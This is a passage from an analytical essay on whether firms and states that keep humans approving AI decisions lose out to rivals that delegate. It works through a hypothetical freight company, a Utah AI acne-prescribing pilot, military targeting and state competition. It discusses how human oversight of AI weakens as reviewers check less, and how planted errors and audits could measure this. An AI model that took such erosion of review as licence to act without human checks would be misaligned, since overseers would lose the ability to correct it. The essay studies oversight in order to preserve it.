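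The proof assumes that pay can't fall below zero. A £1,000 fine for each missed mistake would keep the clerk checking and cost Larkfield very little, since a careful clerk would never pay it. Few clerks would sign that contract, but doctors and others who can lose a licence work under a similar threat.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three other options for employers: they may delay using advanced AI, rely on it entirely and accept the occasional failure, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. A firm under competitive pressure will struggle to justify delay or deliberately worse software to its shareholders. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accordingly cite the paradox as weakening a key check on automation.

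Yin and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy, which is to plant mistakes. If Larkfield made one in every 50 quotes false and paid the clerk £50 for each one caught, a careful check would earn the clerk £1 on average, however rarely the software made mistakes of its own. This would cost at most £50,000 a year for 50,000 quotes. The false quotes have to look like real mistakes, or the clerk will learn to spot them and ignore the rest.

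Planted mistakes also work only when the employer knows the right answer in advance, as with a price that is missing a zero. Nobody can score the decision to keep using a local garage through a bad year. Larkfield can pay its clerk to catch errors, but it is much harder to pay her to exercise judgement, which matters more for gradual disempowerment.

People who supervise AI for their own benefit also stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, a tool in which an AI agent writes and runs programs. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving actions in advance and started watching the agent and stepping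 in when needed, which takes less effort and may be just as good when mistakes are easy to undo.

### Control as good business

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that much oversight of AI is ordinary good management rather than an added burden. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to transformative technologies like electricity and the internet, not to a separate species. They expect firms to want control over AI because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes to be good business. The history of cars offers some support, since selling badly engineered cars stopped making commercial sense once people held manufacturers responsible for safety.

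The argument is right under a condition that is easy to write down. A check pays for itself when

R < p × q × D

where R is the cost of the check, p the chance of a serious mistake, q the chance that the reviewer catches it, and D the damage it would do to the firm. Larkfield's check costs £4. If the software makes a ruinous quote once in 1,000 times and the clerk catches half of them, the desk pays its wages as long as such a quote costs more than £8,000. If the software improves to one in 100,000, the quote would have to cost £800,000, a whole year's profit. And q will probably fall too, for the reasons that Bastani and Cachon give.

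GDPval allows a similar estimate. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts as catastrophic (dangerously wrong or harmful), which is at most 2% of everything it produced. At $86 a review, checking every output would pay for itself by catching these failures alone if they cost about $4,700 each on average. A wrong diagnosis or a bad merger document could easily cost that much. If catastrophes were a tenth as common, the threshold would be $47,000, and mistakes in plenty of medical, legal and financial work would still cost more.

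So the business case for oversight lasts longest where a single mistake can do enormous damage, or where software can repeat a small one thousands of times before anyone notices. In the second case, though, it would be enough for a person to check a few dozen decisions a day rather than approve every one. D also includes only the damage that the firm has to pay for. If Larkfield's software accepts a job that a driver can finish only by skipping rest, most of the risk falls on the driver and on other people on the road. The carmakers changed once the public blamed them for crashes, and Larkfield's board would also care more about tired drivers if somebody made the firm pay for the resulting harm.

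Narayanan's more recent argument relies less on mistakes. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he divides cognitive work into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering a result that somebody is accountable for. In software engineering, AI now writes most of the code, but the number of employed engineers is still growing because deciding and delivering have expanded to fill the time saved. If this holds generally, firms will keep paying people for the work in which human control matters most.

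The interviewer, Yascha Mounk, asked why that should last. Today's firms want somebody to blame when a system fails, but a firm built around AI from the start might organise itself differently. Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement with his critics. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argued that such reorganisation takes decades, just as factories took about 40 years to rebuild around electric power. He made an exception for some discontinuity, such as AI beginning to improve itself.

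Slow change gives people time, but it doesn't keep human control profitable forever. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Expert reviewers, for example, flatly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. This suggests that human judgement will keep its commercial value longest in open-ended work. But Kapoor and his colleagues also criticise resistance to self-driving cars, on the grounds that the cars are safer than human drivers. They value human control for what it achieves, and would give control to a machine that achieves more.

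If review cost less, keeping people in charge would stay profitable for longer. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) argues that too much research goes into replacing people and too little into tools that help people and AI work together. The £4 in the table is partly a result of what developers have chosen to build. Software that showed Larkfield's clerk the three things most likely to be wrong with a quote could cut a ten-minute check to two minutes.

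### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In a pilot that began in Utah in October 2026, the state plans to reduce doctors' oversight of an AI that prescribes acne treatment. Nolla Health's app examines photographs of a patient's face, scores the acne and prescribes a cream or gel. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages of oversight. A doctor reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them weekly. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

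The reason for shrinking the review is its cost. The app costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300. A three-minute check by a doctor at $150 an hour would cost $7.50, more than the monthly fee. Checking only one prescription in ten would reduce that to an average of 75 cents per prescription.

The shortage of doctors matters even more than their fees. According to the company's own figures, reported in KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, the average wait for a dermatologist is 61 days, 11 counties have none, and only about 10% of people with acne ever see one. For many patients, the alternative to an unreviewed prescription is therefore no prescription. Nobody decides whether to treat them because the people qualified to do so are busy, and these missing decisions are as much a drawback of requiring human oversight as doctors' fees are.

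The early stages can catch common mistakes but may miss rare ones. If one prescription in 1,000 were seriously wrong, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the first 500 was. After that, the monthly sample would catch only about one in ten such errors, up to a month late. The company must also tell the state about any adverse event within 24 hours and report how often its AI agrees with the reviewing doctors, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the two agreed more than 96% of the time in the company's own tests, but this doesn't show which was right when they disagreed.

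For acne creams this is a reasonable trade-off, since the most likely harm is red or peeling skin. By the inequality above, a small D can't justify much review. The head of the American Medical Association still objects to AI practising medicine on its own, and doubts it can meet the standards human doctors do. Harder cases may come later. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the company is exploring birth control and that its medical adviser hopes to treat patients from the age of 13. The same schedule could be reckless for a drug with serious side effects.

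Doctors still treat the difficult patients, because the app refers people to a clinician when its confidence is low or the treatment isn't working. In routine cases, doctors no longer make the decision and can only notice a problem afterwards. Every prescription still carries a clinician's name, although no clinician writes it. Utah has been stricter with two other companies whose health pilots it approved, one for refilling medicines and one for pelvic floor therapy. Both need written permission from regulators before they reduce human oversight, so neither can decide alone to save money by cutting it.

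## Whether firms that bear this cost are driven out

Larkfield Freight spends £300,000 a year on its approval desk, and a rival without a desk keeps that money. The objection's third premise is that rivals turn such savings into growth at the expense of the firm that held back. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, predicted that once AI systems are highly skilled, companies that resist handing work and decisions to them "will simply be outcompeted". Economists have long studied how competition removes weaker firms, and they have found that this does happen, but usually much more slowly than it would have to for this prediction to hold.

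### Alchian's travellers

The classic account of selection among firms is Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Economists often assumed that firms maximise profit, although no manager can know in advance which decision will do that. Alchian argued that managers don't have to know, because firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long, the only travellers still moving are those who happened to pick that road.

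This is unsettling for delegation, because an industry could hand its decisions to software without any board voting to do so. In Alchian's example, wages rise and every businessman insists that he hasn't changed his workforce. Firms that happened to employ fewer people still have lower costs and survive more often, so the industry ends up employing fewer people per unit of output. In the same way, every haulier with an approval desk could keep it until the firm closed, and the desks would still disappear if those hauliers closed more often than others.

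A firm can survive without maximizing its profit, though. It only has to make some profit and do better than its actual competitors, which are imperfect too. Larkfield, with a profit of £800,000 a year, can survive as long as freight prices hold up.

Later theorists found that, even in models, selection doesn't always favour efficient firms. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a survey of this work, describes a model by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter in which the most profitable firms reinvest their earnings and come to dominate. But that model held prices fixed and gave every firm the same technology. When Blume and Easley let prices respond, a firm's relative profitability depended on which other firms held the capital, and inefficient firms could drive out efficient ones. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found that a firm maximising expected profit for its owners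 pays out whatever it holds above a certain reserve, so a long enough run of bad luck will bankrupt it. The rules that give a firm the best chance of surviving are therefore different from the ones that make its owners the most money.

### Twice the output from the same inputs

Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, found that in the average narrow US manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of efficiency makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Syverson (2012), in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, gives saw blades as an example of such an industry. In China and India the ratio is over five. If selection were quick, plants that make the same thing would be about equally efficient, because the less efficient ones would have closed.

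The productivity gaps have also widened. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity* (2024), in the average US manufacturing industry in 1987, a plant at the 75th percentile of productivity produced about 2.3 times as much per hour of work as a plant at the 25th percentile. By 2021, the ratio was about 2.6. Machinery accounts for part of the difference, but the gap also widened when the Bureau counted all inputs.

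Larkfield's desk costs 0.75% of its turnover. Next to a twofold gap in efficiency, that is a very small handicap.

This is only limited reassurance, for two reasons. First, Syverson also reports that more productive plants are more likely to survive in almost every country, period and industry economists have examined. Second, inefficiency is often temporary. Only about 60 to 80% of a plant's productivity lead or lag carries over to the next year, so some of the least productive plants are improving and others are about to close. A haulier that keeps its desk on principle, by contrast, has chosen a lasting disadvantage.

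Efficient plants don't take the whole market, partly because customers can't always switch easily between producers. Where they can't, a cheaper rival gains little by undercutting (Syverson 2004). Smith, Blackwood and colleagues, in *National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion*, also point to differences in technology and to frictions that keep workers and capital from moving. These frictions may be getting worse. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, found that employment at US businesses has become less responsive to their productivity in recent decades, so more productive businesses still expand, but by less than they used to.

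The most direct test is whether more productive firms grow faster. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, followed about 36,000 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2007. Productivity accounted for only 14 to 19% of the variation in sales growth in the typical industry. Nearly all of that came from changes in a firm's productivity, and hardly any from how productive it was compared with its competitors. Selection was no stronger in Britain and the United States, where one might expect competition to be harsher. The data could not separate firms that closed from firms that dropped out of the records, so the results cover growth but not bankruptcy.

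*Corporate performances and market selection* (Secchi et al., 2010), an earlier study of Italian and French firms, found that efficient firms earned persistently higher profits but grew only slightly faster, if at all. If hauliers are similar, Larkfield's owners should expect to be poorer than their rivals for a long time without their company shrinking much.

### From a growth gap to a market share

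How long a restrained group of firms can hold out depends on how much more slowly it grows. Suppose that half the market, by sales, belongs to hauliers with approval desks, and that these hauliers grow more slowly than the rest by a constant yearly rate d. After t years, the ratio of their sales to their rivals' sales is e^(−dt). They have a tenth of the market when that ratio reaches one to nine, so

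t = ln 9 / d ≈ 2.2 / d.

| Growth gap per year | Years to fall from 50% to 25% | Years to fall from 50% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 110 | 220 |
| 2% | 55 | 110 |
| 5% | 22 | 44 |
| 20% | 5.5 | 11 |
| 100% | 1.1 | 2.2 |

At 2%, the restrained firms would outlast everyone now working in them. At 20%, a manager would see most of the decline within one career. At 100%, which is conceivable where speed decides everything, as in high-speed trading, the firms would last about two years. People who disagree about whether holding back is hopeless or fine may have different rows of this table in mind.

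Larkfield belongs near the top. If a lorry costs £100,000, a rival can use the £300,000 it saves each year to buy three more, or 1% of a 300-lorry fleet. If the rival can also borrow £3 for every extra £1 it earns, it can buy 12, and the gap in annual growth rises to 4%. The restrained hauliers would then fall to a tenth of the market in 55 years.

Even this may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a constant cost advantage produces constant extra growth. Dosi and colleagues estimate that a firm whose productivity rises by 10% typically sells about 2% more that year, with no further gain afterwards. If freight worked the same way, hauliers that closed their desks would gain a little market share once. To keep growing two percentage points faster than Larkfield, they would have to raise their productivity another 10% relative to Larkfield's every year. These are correlations from factories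 two decades ago, so nobody should rely on the exact numbers. But they suggest that a firm is in much less danger from a fixed cost disadvantage than from one that grows.

### Whether users of AI are outgrowing other firms

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 American, British, German and Australian firms between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69% used AI, but about nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% on average. If a restrained firm missed all of that extra output and its rivals got all of it, the growth gap would be less than 0.3% a year. At that rate, the firm's market share would take about eight centuries to fall from half to a tenth.

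That figure is only slightly reassuring. AI has improved a good deal since the executives answered, and a few rivals could gain far more than the average. The survey also leaves out companies that don't exist yet.

Adoption is also uneven. The US Census Bureau, whose survey uses different questions and gives small firms more weight, found that 17 to 20% of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. The businesses that used it accounted for 32% of employment from November 2025 to January 2026, so larger firms were more likely to use it. Yotzov and colleagues cite a McKinsey estimate that 88% of organisations used AI in 2025.

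The firms that spend the most on AI seem to gain more from it. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, matched payments to AI vendors with employment records at 21,559 US firms. They compared each adopter with firms that would later spend about as heavily on AI but had not started. Over the two years after adoption, headcount at the heaviest spenders was 10.2% higher than this comparison implied, while light spenders showed no clear change. If sales grew in step with headcount, the gap would be roughly 5% a year, which corresponds to the 44-year row of the table.

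It is hard to know how much of this was caused by AI. Adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing than other firms. Comparing them with later adopters helps, but a firm may well start buying AI just when it expects to expand. The gains were also concentrated in information businesses.

Other studies also link AI to firm growth. *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (2026) found that companies with AI patents grow faster than companies with other kinds of patents, and that an AI patent adds $71 million to a firm's market value on average. Most of those companies develop AI, though, whereas a haulier would only use it. The briefing paper *AI Trade and Firm Dynamics* reports higher sales among firms that adopt AI, with the largest gains for exporters and smaller gains for very large firms.

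These studies compare firms that use AI, or use it heavily, with firms that don't, rather than firms that keep human approval with firms that drop it. Larkfield already uses AI to draft every quote and has refused only the version that signs contracts by itself, so it may get most of the growth that adopters enjoy. The heavy spenders in the study by Kharazian and colleagues were hiring people in sales, finance and customer service, so they clearly still wanted staff, although headcounts don't show who makes the decisions.

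### What shelters a firm and what exposes it

A firm that customers can't easily replace is safer than the averages suggest. If Larkfield owns the only refrigerated depot near a port, a rival that quotes 0.75% less won't win much of its business. But the same discount could decide every contract if Larkfield carries standard pallets between motorway junctions, where customers care only about price and arrival time.

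Dutta and Radner's result shows why patient owners also help a firm survive. A family that leaves its profits in the company builds up a reserve that can absorb several bad years. Owners who take out as much as they sensibly can will do better on average, until losses exceed the smaller reserve they have left in the company.

Some customers will pay more for human work. If every Larkfield customer paid 0.75% more for contracts that a person had approved, the premium would cover the cost of the desk. If only customers who provide a tenth of Larkfield's turnover were willing to pay extra, they would have to pay 7.5% more, which is a large increase for a supermarket to accept.

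People value some things more when a person made them. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments in which participants valued pictures less when they were labelled as AI-made, even if they couldn't tell the difference. Art is probably a favourable case, because its buyers are paying partly for the artist, whereas buyers of a service like haulage have little reason to care whether a person provided it.

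Another problem with relying on this premium to slow gradual disempowerment is that customers who pay extra for human service usually pay for a person they can see, such as a barista or a nurse. Software can still set that person's hours, choose the suppliers and decide whom to fire. A café could therefore earn a large premium for its human staff even if none of them had any say in how it was run.

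However, Larkfield keeps only 2% of its turnover as profit, so even a small fall in freight prices could put it into loss. Smaller firms are generally more exposed to competitive pressure. Dosi and colleagues found that selection was harsher on firms with fewer than 250 employees. The small hauliers that Larkfield hires when it runs short of lorries would probably feel the pressure before Larkfield did.

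Outside investors can add to this pressure by selling their shares in a company that earns less than it could, or by voting for a board that will close the desk. But Blume and Easley point out that investors with mistaken expectations may also put capital into firms that don't maximise profit, and those firms can survive for as long as the investors keep backing them. An AI-run haulier with enthusiastic backers could quote below cost for years, and Larkfield might then close even if its desk paid for itself.

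New entrants are probably the greatest danger, and the evidence on existing firms is least useful for judging them. A company that starts with AI doesn't have to lay off clerks or change established practices. It can also grow from almost nothing, faster than any established haulier could. By the same arithmetic as before, entrants with 1% of the market need about 4.6/d years to reach half of it, which is 23 years if they outgrow everyone else by 20% a year and less than five if they do so by 100%.

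### Copying and widening gaps

A defender of the objection can accept all of this and reply that Larkfield's board will copy successful rivals rather than wait to go bankrupt, as Alchian expected firms to do. When managers can't tell which decision is best, copying a visible success spares them from making a real choice of their own, which would look inexcusable if it went wrong. A director who insists on keeping the desk will have to explain every lost contract, but is safe closing it along with everyone else, even if that turns out badly.

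Recent adoption of AI fits this description fairly well. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms were using AI but nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity, so many firms had evidently adopted it before they had any results. Some of them surely expected gains later, but managers who act on expected gains can also drop a limit long before it loses them any customers.

The productivity gaps are evidence against fast copying in general. If laggards could easily imitate the best plant in their industry, a twofold difference wouldn't last for decades. Whatever makes one saw-blade factory twice as productive as another is presumably hard to see and harder to reproduce, but closing an approval desk is easy. The vendor already sells the version without approval, and Larkfield could switch it on within days. Copying is therefore likely to be much faster for delegation than for most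 of what makes firms productive, and it threatens Larkfield's desk more immediately than bankruptcy does. It could also help preserve the desk, if a rival's software signed a ruinous contract and other hauliers became wary of delegation.

The other reply is that the growth gap will widen. If it stayed at 1% a year, the restrained hauliers would take 220 years to fall from half the market to a tenth. If it started at 1% and doubled every five years, they would take 25 years. If it doubled every year, they would take seven, and a board could dismiss the gap as noise for the first three.

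Oversight costs Larkfield the clerks' wages and the profit it forgoes on bids it has no time to check. The wages are a fixed disadvantage, and firms have survived far larger ones. But the forgone profit grows as the software gets better and cheaper, and a rival that doesn't check its bids can take all of it, which can widen the gap between the two firms.

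## Whether states that bear this cost lose power

A state can limit delegation to AI in its own ministries and army, or pass a law that binds the firms on its territory. According to the objection's third premise, less careful states will then turn their advantage into power. A firm at such a disadvantage can go bankrupt, but states rarely cease to exist. A restrained state is more likely to abandon its limits under pressure, or to keep them and have less and less say in what happens to it.

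Governments worry about losing power because no higher authority protects them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that even states that do not want to dominate others guard their relative power, since threats can arise unexpectedly and help is uncertain. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, which covers the past 226 years, calls competition between great powers endemic to the system of industrial states.

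### Two centuries without guns

In *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that competition between states strongly affects how well each of them treats its own people. Kulveit and colleagues quote the article's claim that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". An invention that looks beneficial can therefore leave people worse off if it helps unequal states compete. Farming may be an early example. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the typical person's health and welfare probably declined between the agricultural and industrial revolutions, yet farming spread across most of the world.

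Dafoe had made a broader version of the argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). The paper argues that people can make uncompetitive choices locally and for a while, but that military and economic competition limits which choices last. Some historians say that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that competition "forces us through".

The main case in the interview is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. In Dafoe's telling, the government gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until nobody knew how. That lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated their cannon, and gave the Japanese white flags to wave when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He promised to return with more ships. After 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the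 West, and within several decades Japan could fight the United States and Britain for control of Asia.

Japan's case supports the objection, because its choice lasted only until a stronger power decided to end it. But the choice lasted two centuries, and Japan survived and did not stay weak. If a state could keep people in charge of important decisions for even 20 years and then catch up as Japan did, most people would call that a success.

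The sea protected Japan. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggests that a country on the Asian steppe would have feared invasion much sooner and had far less freedom. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though the fear of falling behind an adversary can still push governments into reform. Milner and Solstad found in *Technological Change and the International System* that over the past two hundred years countries adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated in the international system. So the pressure on a state that holds back depends partly on how power is spread among other states.

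Rulers may also want to delegate for reasons unrelated to foreign rivals. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* argues that international competition speeds up centralisation only where states already have reasons to prefer direct rule, and that leaders extract as much as they can from their populations regardless of how much competition they face. If that is right, a treaty that ended rivalry between states would not stop a ruler from replacing uncooperative officials with software.

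Outsiders can't easily tell how much competitive pressure a government is under. Dafoe thinks societies respond to defeats they can foresee, before they happen. Dafoe admits that this makes the theory hard to test, because the same behaviour could equally be attributed to ideology. A minister who wants to automate a department can always cite a foreign rival as the reason, whether or not the rival is gaining anything.

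### What oil states can and can't show

Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries forgo the economic benefits of AI to protect their people's influence, the states whose people are most disempowered may end up with the most powerful economies. This can happen only if a state can grow strong without relying on its people.

Until now, states have found it difficult to neglect their citizens because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed after two generations. Competition between states has therefore helped ordinary people somewhat, but only because a state's strength depended on them. If AI replaces these workers and soldiers, the same competition could favour governments that neglect their citizens.

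Kulveit compares such governments to oil states, which can use their revenue to buy the loyalty of the army and elites. Citizens of these states pay little tax, so they have less reason to take part in politics. But the timing of the revenue may matter a great deal. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one.

The comparison with oil states is much weaker as evidence about power. Oil states have not come to dominate the world, and rivals without oil could not copy them, whereas AI is easier to copy. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, describes how sovereign territorial states gained an advantage over other kinds of political organisation because their more rational economies made them better able to wage war. A state that replaced its people with AI could gain a similar advantage if this made it faster in war, richer or better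 run, but these would put very different amounts of pressure on its rivals.

### A target every 86 seconds

The military pressure is clearest in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. An army that chose its targets much more slowly might lose its missiles before it could fire them.

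One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

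If a person did approve every target, Maven's speed is not evidence that armies have to give up human approval. If a careful check took half an hour, a thousand checks would take 500 hours, which about 63 officers could complete in one eight-hour shift. Any large army could supply that many. The officers would have to be willing and able to reject what the software proposed, and their checks would be too slow for an incoming missile, when there may be only seconds to decide.

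A limit on military delegation can therefore be a small disadvantage in planned strikes on buildings but a disastrous one in air defence. If the officials are right about Minab, more careful checking would have improved the campaign by every measure except the number of targets.

### Growth gaps and defence budgets

Economic growth puts less immediate pressure on a state, but it affects everything the state can do. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding calls economic power the most fungible kind, meaning the easiest for a state to turn into other kinds.

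Suppose two states start with equal economies, and the faster-growing one always spends 2% of its income on defence. If the other grows more slowly by a constant yearly rate d, then after t years it can match that spending only by devoting this share of its own income to defence:

share = 2% × e^(dt)

| Growth gap per year | Share needed after 10 years | Share needed after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
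| 0.3% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 3.3% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 5.4% | 40% |
| 30% | 40% | More than its whole income |

The forecasts that Yotzov and colleagues collected imply roughly the gap in the top row, which a state could bear for generations. At 5%, it would eventually need to spend about the same share of its income on defence as the United States did in the late 1960s, which is painful but possible. At 30%, it would have about a decade before matching its rival became hopeless.

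A state can be safe from invasion without matching its rival's army, but being weaker can still put it at a disadvantage. In the model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018), arms also influence how states settle their disputes, so a restrained state might lose a dispute over fishing rights or tariffs even without a war. States in the model can agree to limit their military competition, but only within a "war constraint", because an agreement won't work if one side would do better by attacking.

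### Abu Dhabi's AI-native government

Administrative efficiency is the weakest of these pressures, though governments may act on it first. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems could work around the clock, issue new regulations almost instantly and eventually cost less than human officials. Rulers may also like AI systems because software they can control won't take bribes, build up a power base or refuse an order on principle.

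Abu Dhabi has one of the most ambitious programmes. Its digital strategy for 2025 to 2027 sets aside 13 billion dirhams, about $3.5 billion, to automate all government processes and create what officials call the world's first AI-native government. Foreign competition can't be the main explanation, because Abu Dhabi is a rich oil producer and slow administration wouldn't lead a neighbour to conquer it.

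Keeping officials could still be expensive for a poorer country. Suppose it spends 5% of national income on their wages and AI could save two-fifths of that. Keeping them would cost 2% of national income, as much as the defence budget in the example above. But this cost, like the wages of Larkfield's clerks, is fixed and doesn't compound from year to year.

The disadvantage would start to compound if slow officials held up the rest of the economy, for instance by taking three years to approve a power station. A government could avoid much of this delay by requiring fewer permits or letting software handle the simple ones. It could still have a person decide whether to take away somebody's disability benefit, since foreign rivals would gain little from the hour that takes.

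### Small states and human soldiers

Since 1945, conquest has very rarely eliminated a recognised state. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an international coalition restored it within seven months. *The State Made the System and the System Made the State* (Griffiths and McCall, 2026) argues that when states interact a lot, statehood depends more on acceptance by other states. This helps small countries, which can also sell to markets far larger than their own and rely on stronger allies for protection.

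Surviving with little international power is still valuable if citizens keep influence over their own government. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has little influence over world affairs, but its citizens have a good deal of influence over how the country is run. A small state that kept people in charge of its courts and ministries could preserve the same influence for its citizens, even if larger states handed these institutions over to AI. It would, however, depend on the goodwill of allies that might be delegating more and more of their own decisions to AI.

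A larger state can also treat its civil service differently from its army. Foreign rivals put little direct pressure on a benefits office, so officials can keep making its decisions even if software runs the air defences. This separation may be hard to maintain, because a government that fears a rival may come to regard every department as part of its defences. Desch (2009), in *War and strong states, peace and weak states?*, finds that the world wars and the Cold War increased the scope of states.

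Citizens are safer when soldiers can refuse orders, but competition makes human involvement hardest to keep in the army. An army that no longer needs soldiers to fight abroad may not need their consent to use force at home either. A state can reduce this danger by separating domestic policing from foreign defence and keeping its police human, since they don't have to keep pace with a foreign army.

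### Restraint as self-defence

Restraint can also make a state safer. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the possibility that other countries would attack the United States first, even at the risk of nuclear war, if they came to believe that American AI would soon let it threaten their survival. Patell and Guest therefore examine how the United States could credibly promise not to use AI this way. They cite the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable, at the expense of its ability to win a nuclear war.

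This is restraint in using power against other states, and a government could practise it while delegating a great deal to AI at home. But human control can make a promise of restraint more believable. Patell and Guest consider, among other measures, changes to war powers and to the government's internal processes for using AI. Other states might have less cause to strike first if they could see that people had to approve an attack and had reasons to refuse.

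Patell and Guest don't claim that restraint is the best way to prevent such a war, and they give two reasons rivals might doubt the promise. A sacrifice that looks large today may seem trivial to a state that AI has made vastly richer and stronger, so making it now proves little about what that state will do later. Leaders also change their minds and lose office. The promise is easier to believe if rivals doubt that AI could give one country such an advantage, or expect to catch up soon.

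### If the growth gap becomes very large

The replies hold up well while the gap in annual growth is about a percentage point, but most of them weaken if it reaches 30%. Japan could catch up by studying foreign books and machines for a few decades, but with a 30% gap a rival would become 20 times larger in the first ten years, and a state that waited might never recover. Trade would give a restrained state less protection, because a far richer country would need its goods less. Alliances might still help, but only with a state that had kept pace.

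The case for keeping human officials is stronger. Keeping them costs a fixed share of income, so dismissing them would do little to close a gap of 30% a year, unless their slowness caused it. A state would have to drop only the limits that slow its industry or research, and perhaps those on the most time-critical parts of its defence.

Nuclear weapons could protect a restrained state that had fallen far behind economically. Patell and Guest point out that a stronger rival could dominate such a state only by reducing the harm from retaliation to a level the rival could accept, which would be technically demanding. A slow-growing nuclear power could therefore keep its independence for a long time, unless AI made disarming it possible.

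A state without such weapons would have to rely on the stronger state's restraint just when that restraint was hardest to guarantee. By then, anything the stronger state had staked on its promise would matter little to it, and the leaders who made the promise might have left office.

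## Measures that one firm or state can sustain alone

A measure that puts almost no burden on a firm or state gives rivals almost no advantage, so the firm or state can keep it up whatever they do. Other measures can last because they bring enough benefit to offset their burden, make the adopter more competitive, or change how rivals behave.

### Counting who decides

Measuring delegation is probably the cheapest remedy that Kulveit and colleagues propose. Larkfield Freight's software already records when a clerk opens a quote, when she closes it and what she decides. Somebody might need a few days a year to turn those records into the figures Boudreaux suggested on overrides, time and the range of tasks the system handles.

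A fall in overrides is hard to interpret, because a clerk overrides the software less often both when it improves and when she stops checking its quotes. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, describes people questioning a system less as it proves fast and consistent, so both are likely to happen at once. Larkfield could distinguish them by having a second person recheck a random sample of 500 of the software's quotes each year, which would cost £2,000 at £4 each. If the clerk rejects 1% of quotes and the recheck finds that 1.2% are bad, she may be catching most of the bad ones. If it finds that 4% are bad, she is missing at least three-quarters of them.

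Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose measures that would also work for a parliament or an army. These track the size and membership of the smallest decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision whatever everyone else wants. Suppose three managers at Larkfield hire drivers by majority vote, so any two of them can decide. If the software takes over one seat, it belongs to two of the three possible pairs, but every pair still includes a person. If it takes over a second seat, it can hire on its own. A decision still needs two votes in each case, so Larkfield would notice the change only by looking at who casts them.

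Counting the votes that humans hold can miss what determines the options they vote on. If the software cuts 200 applicants to a shortlist of five, three human managers can hire only people the software picked, even though they hold every vote. Larkfield could have a manager draw up a second shortlist from all the applicants for one vacancy in ten, and see how often the panel prefers somebody the software left out.

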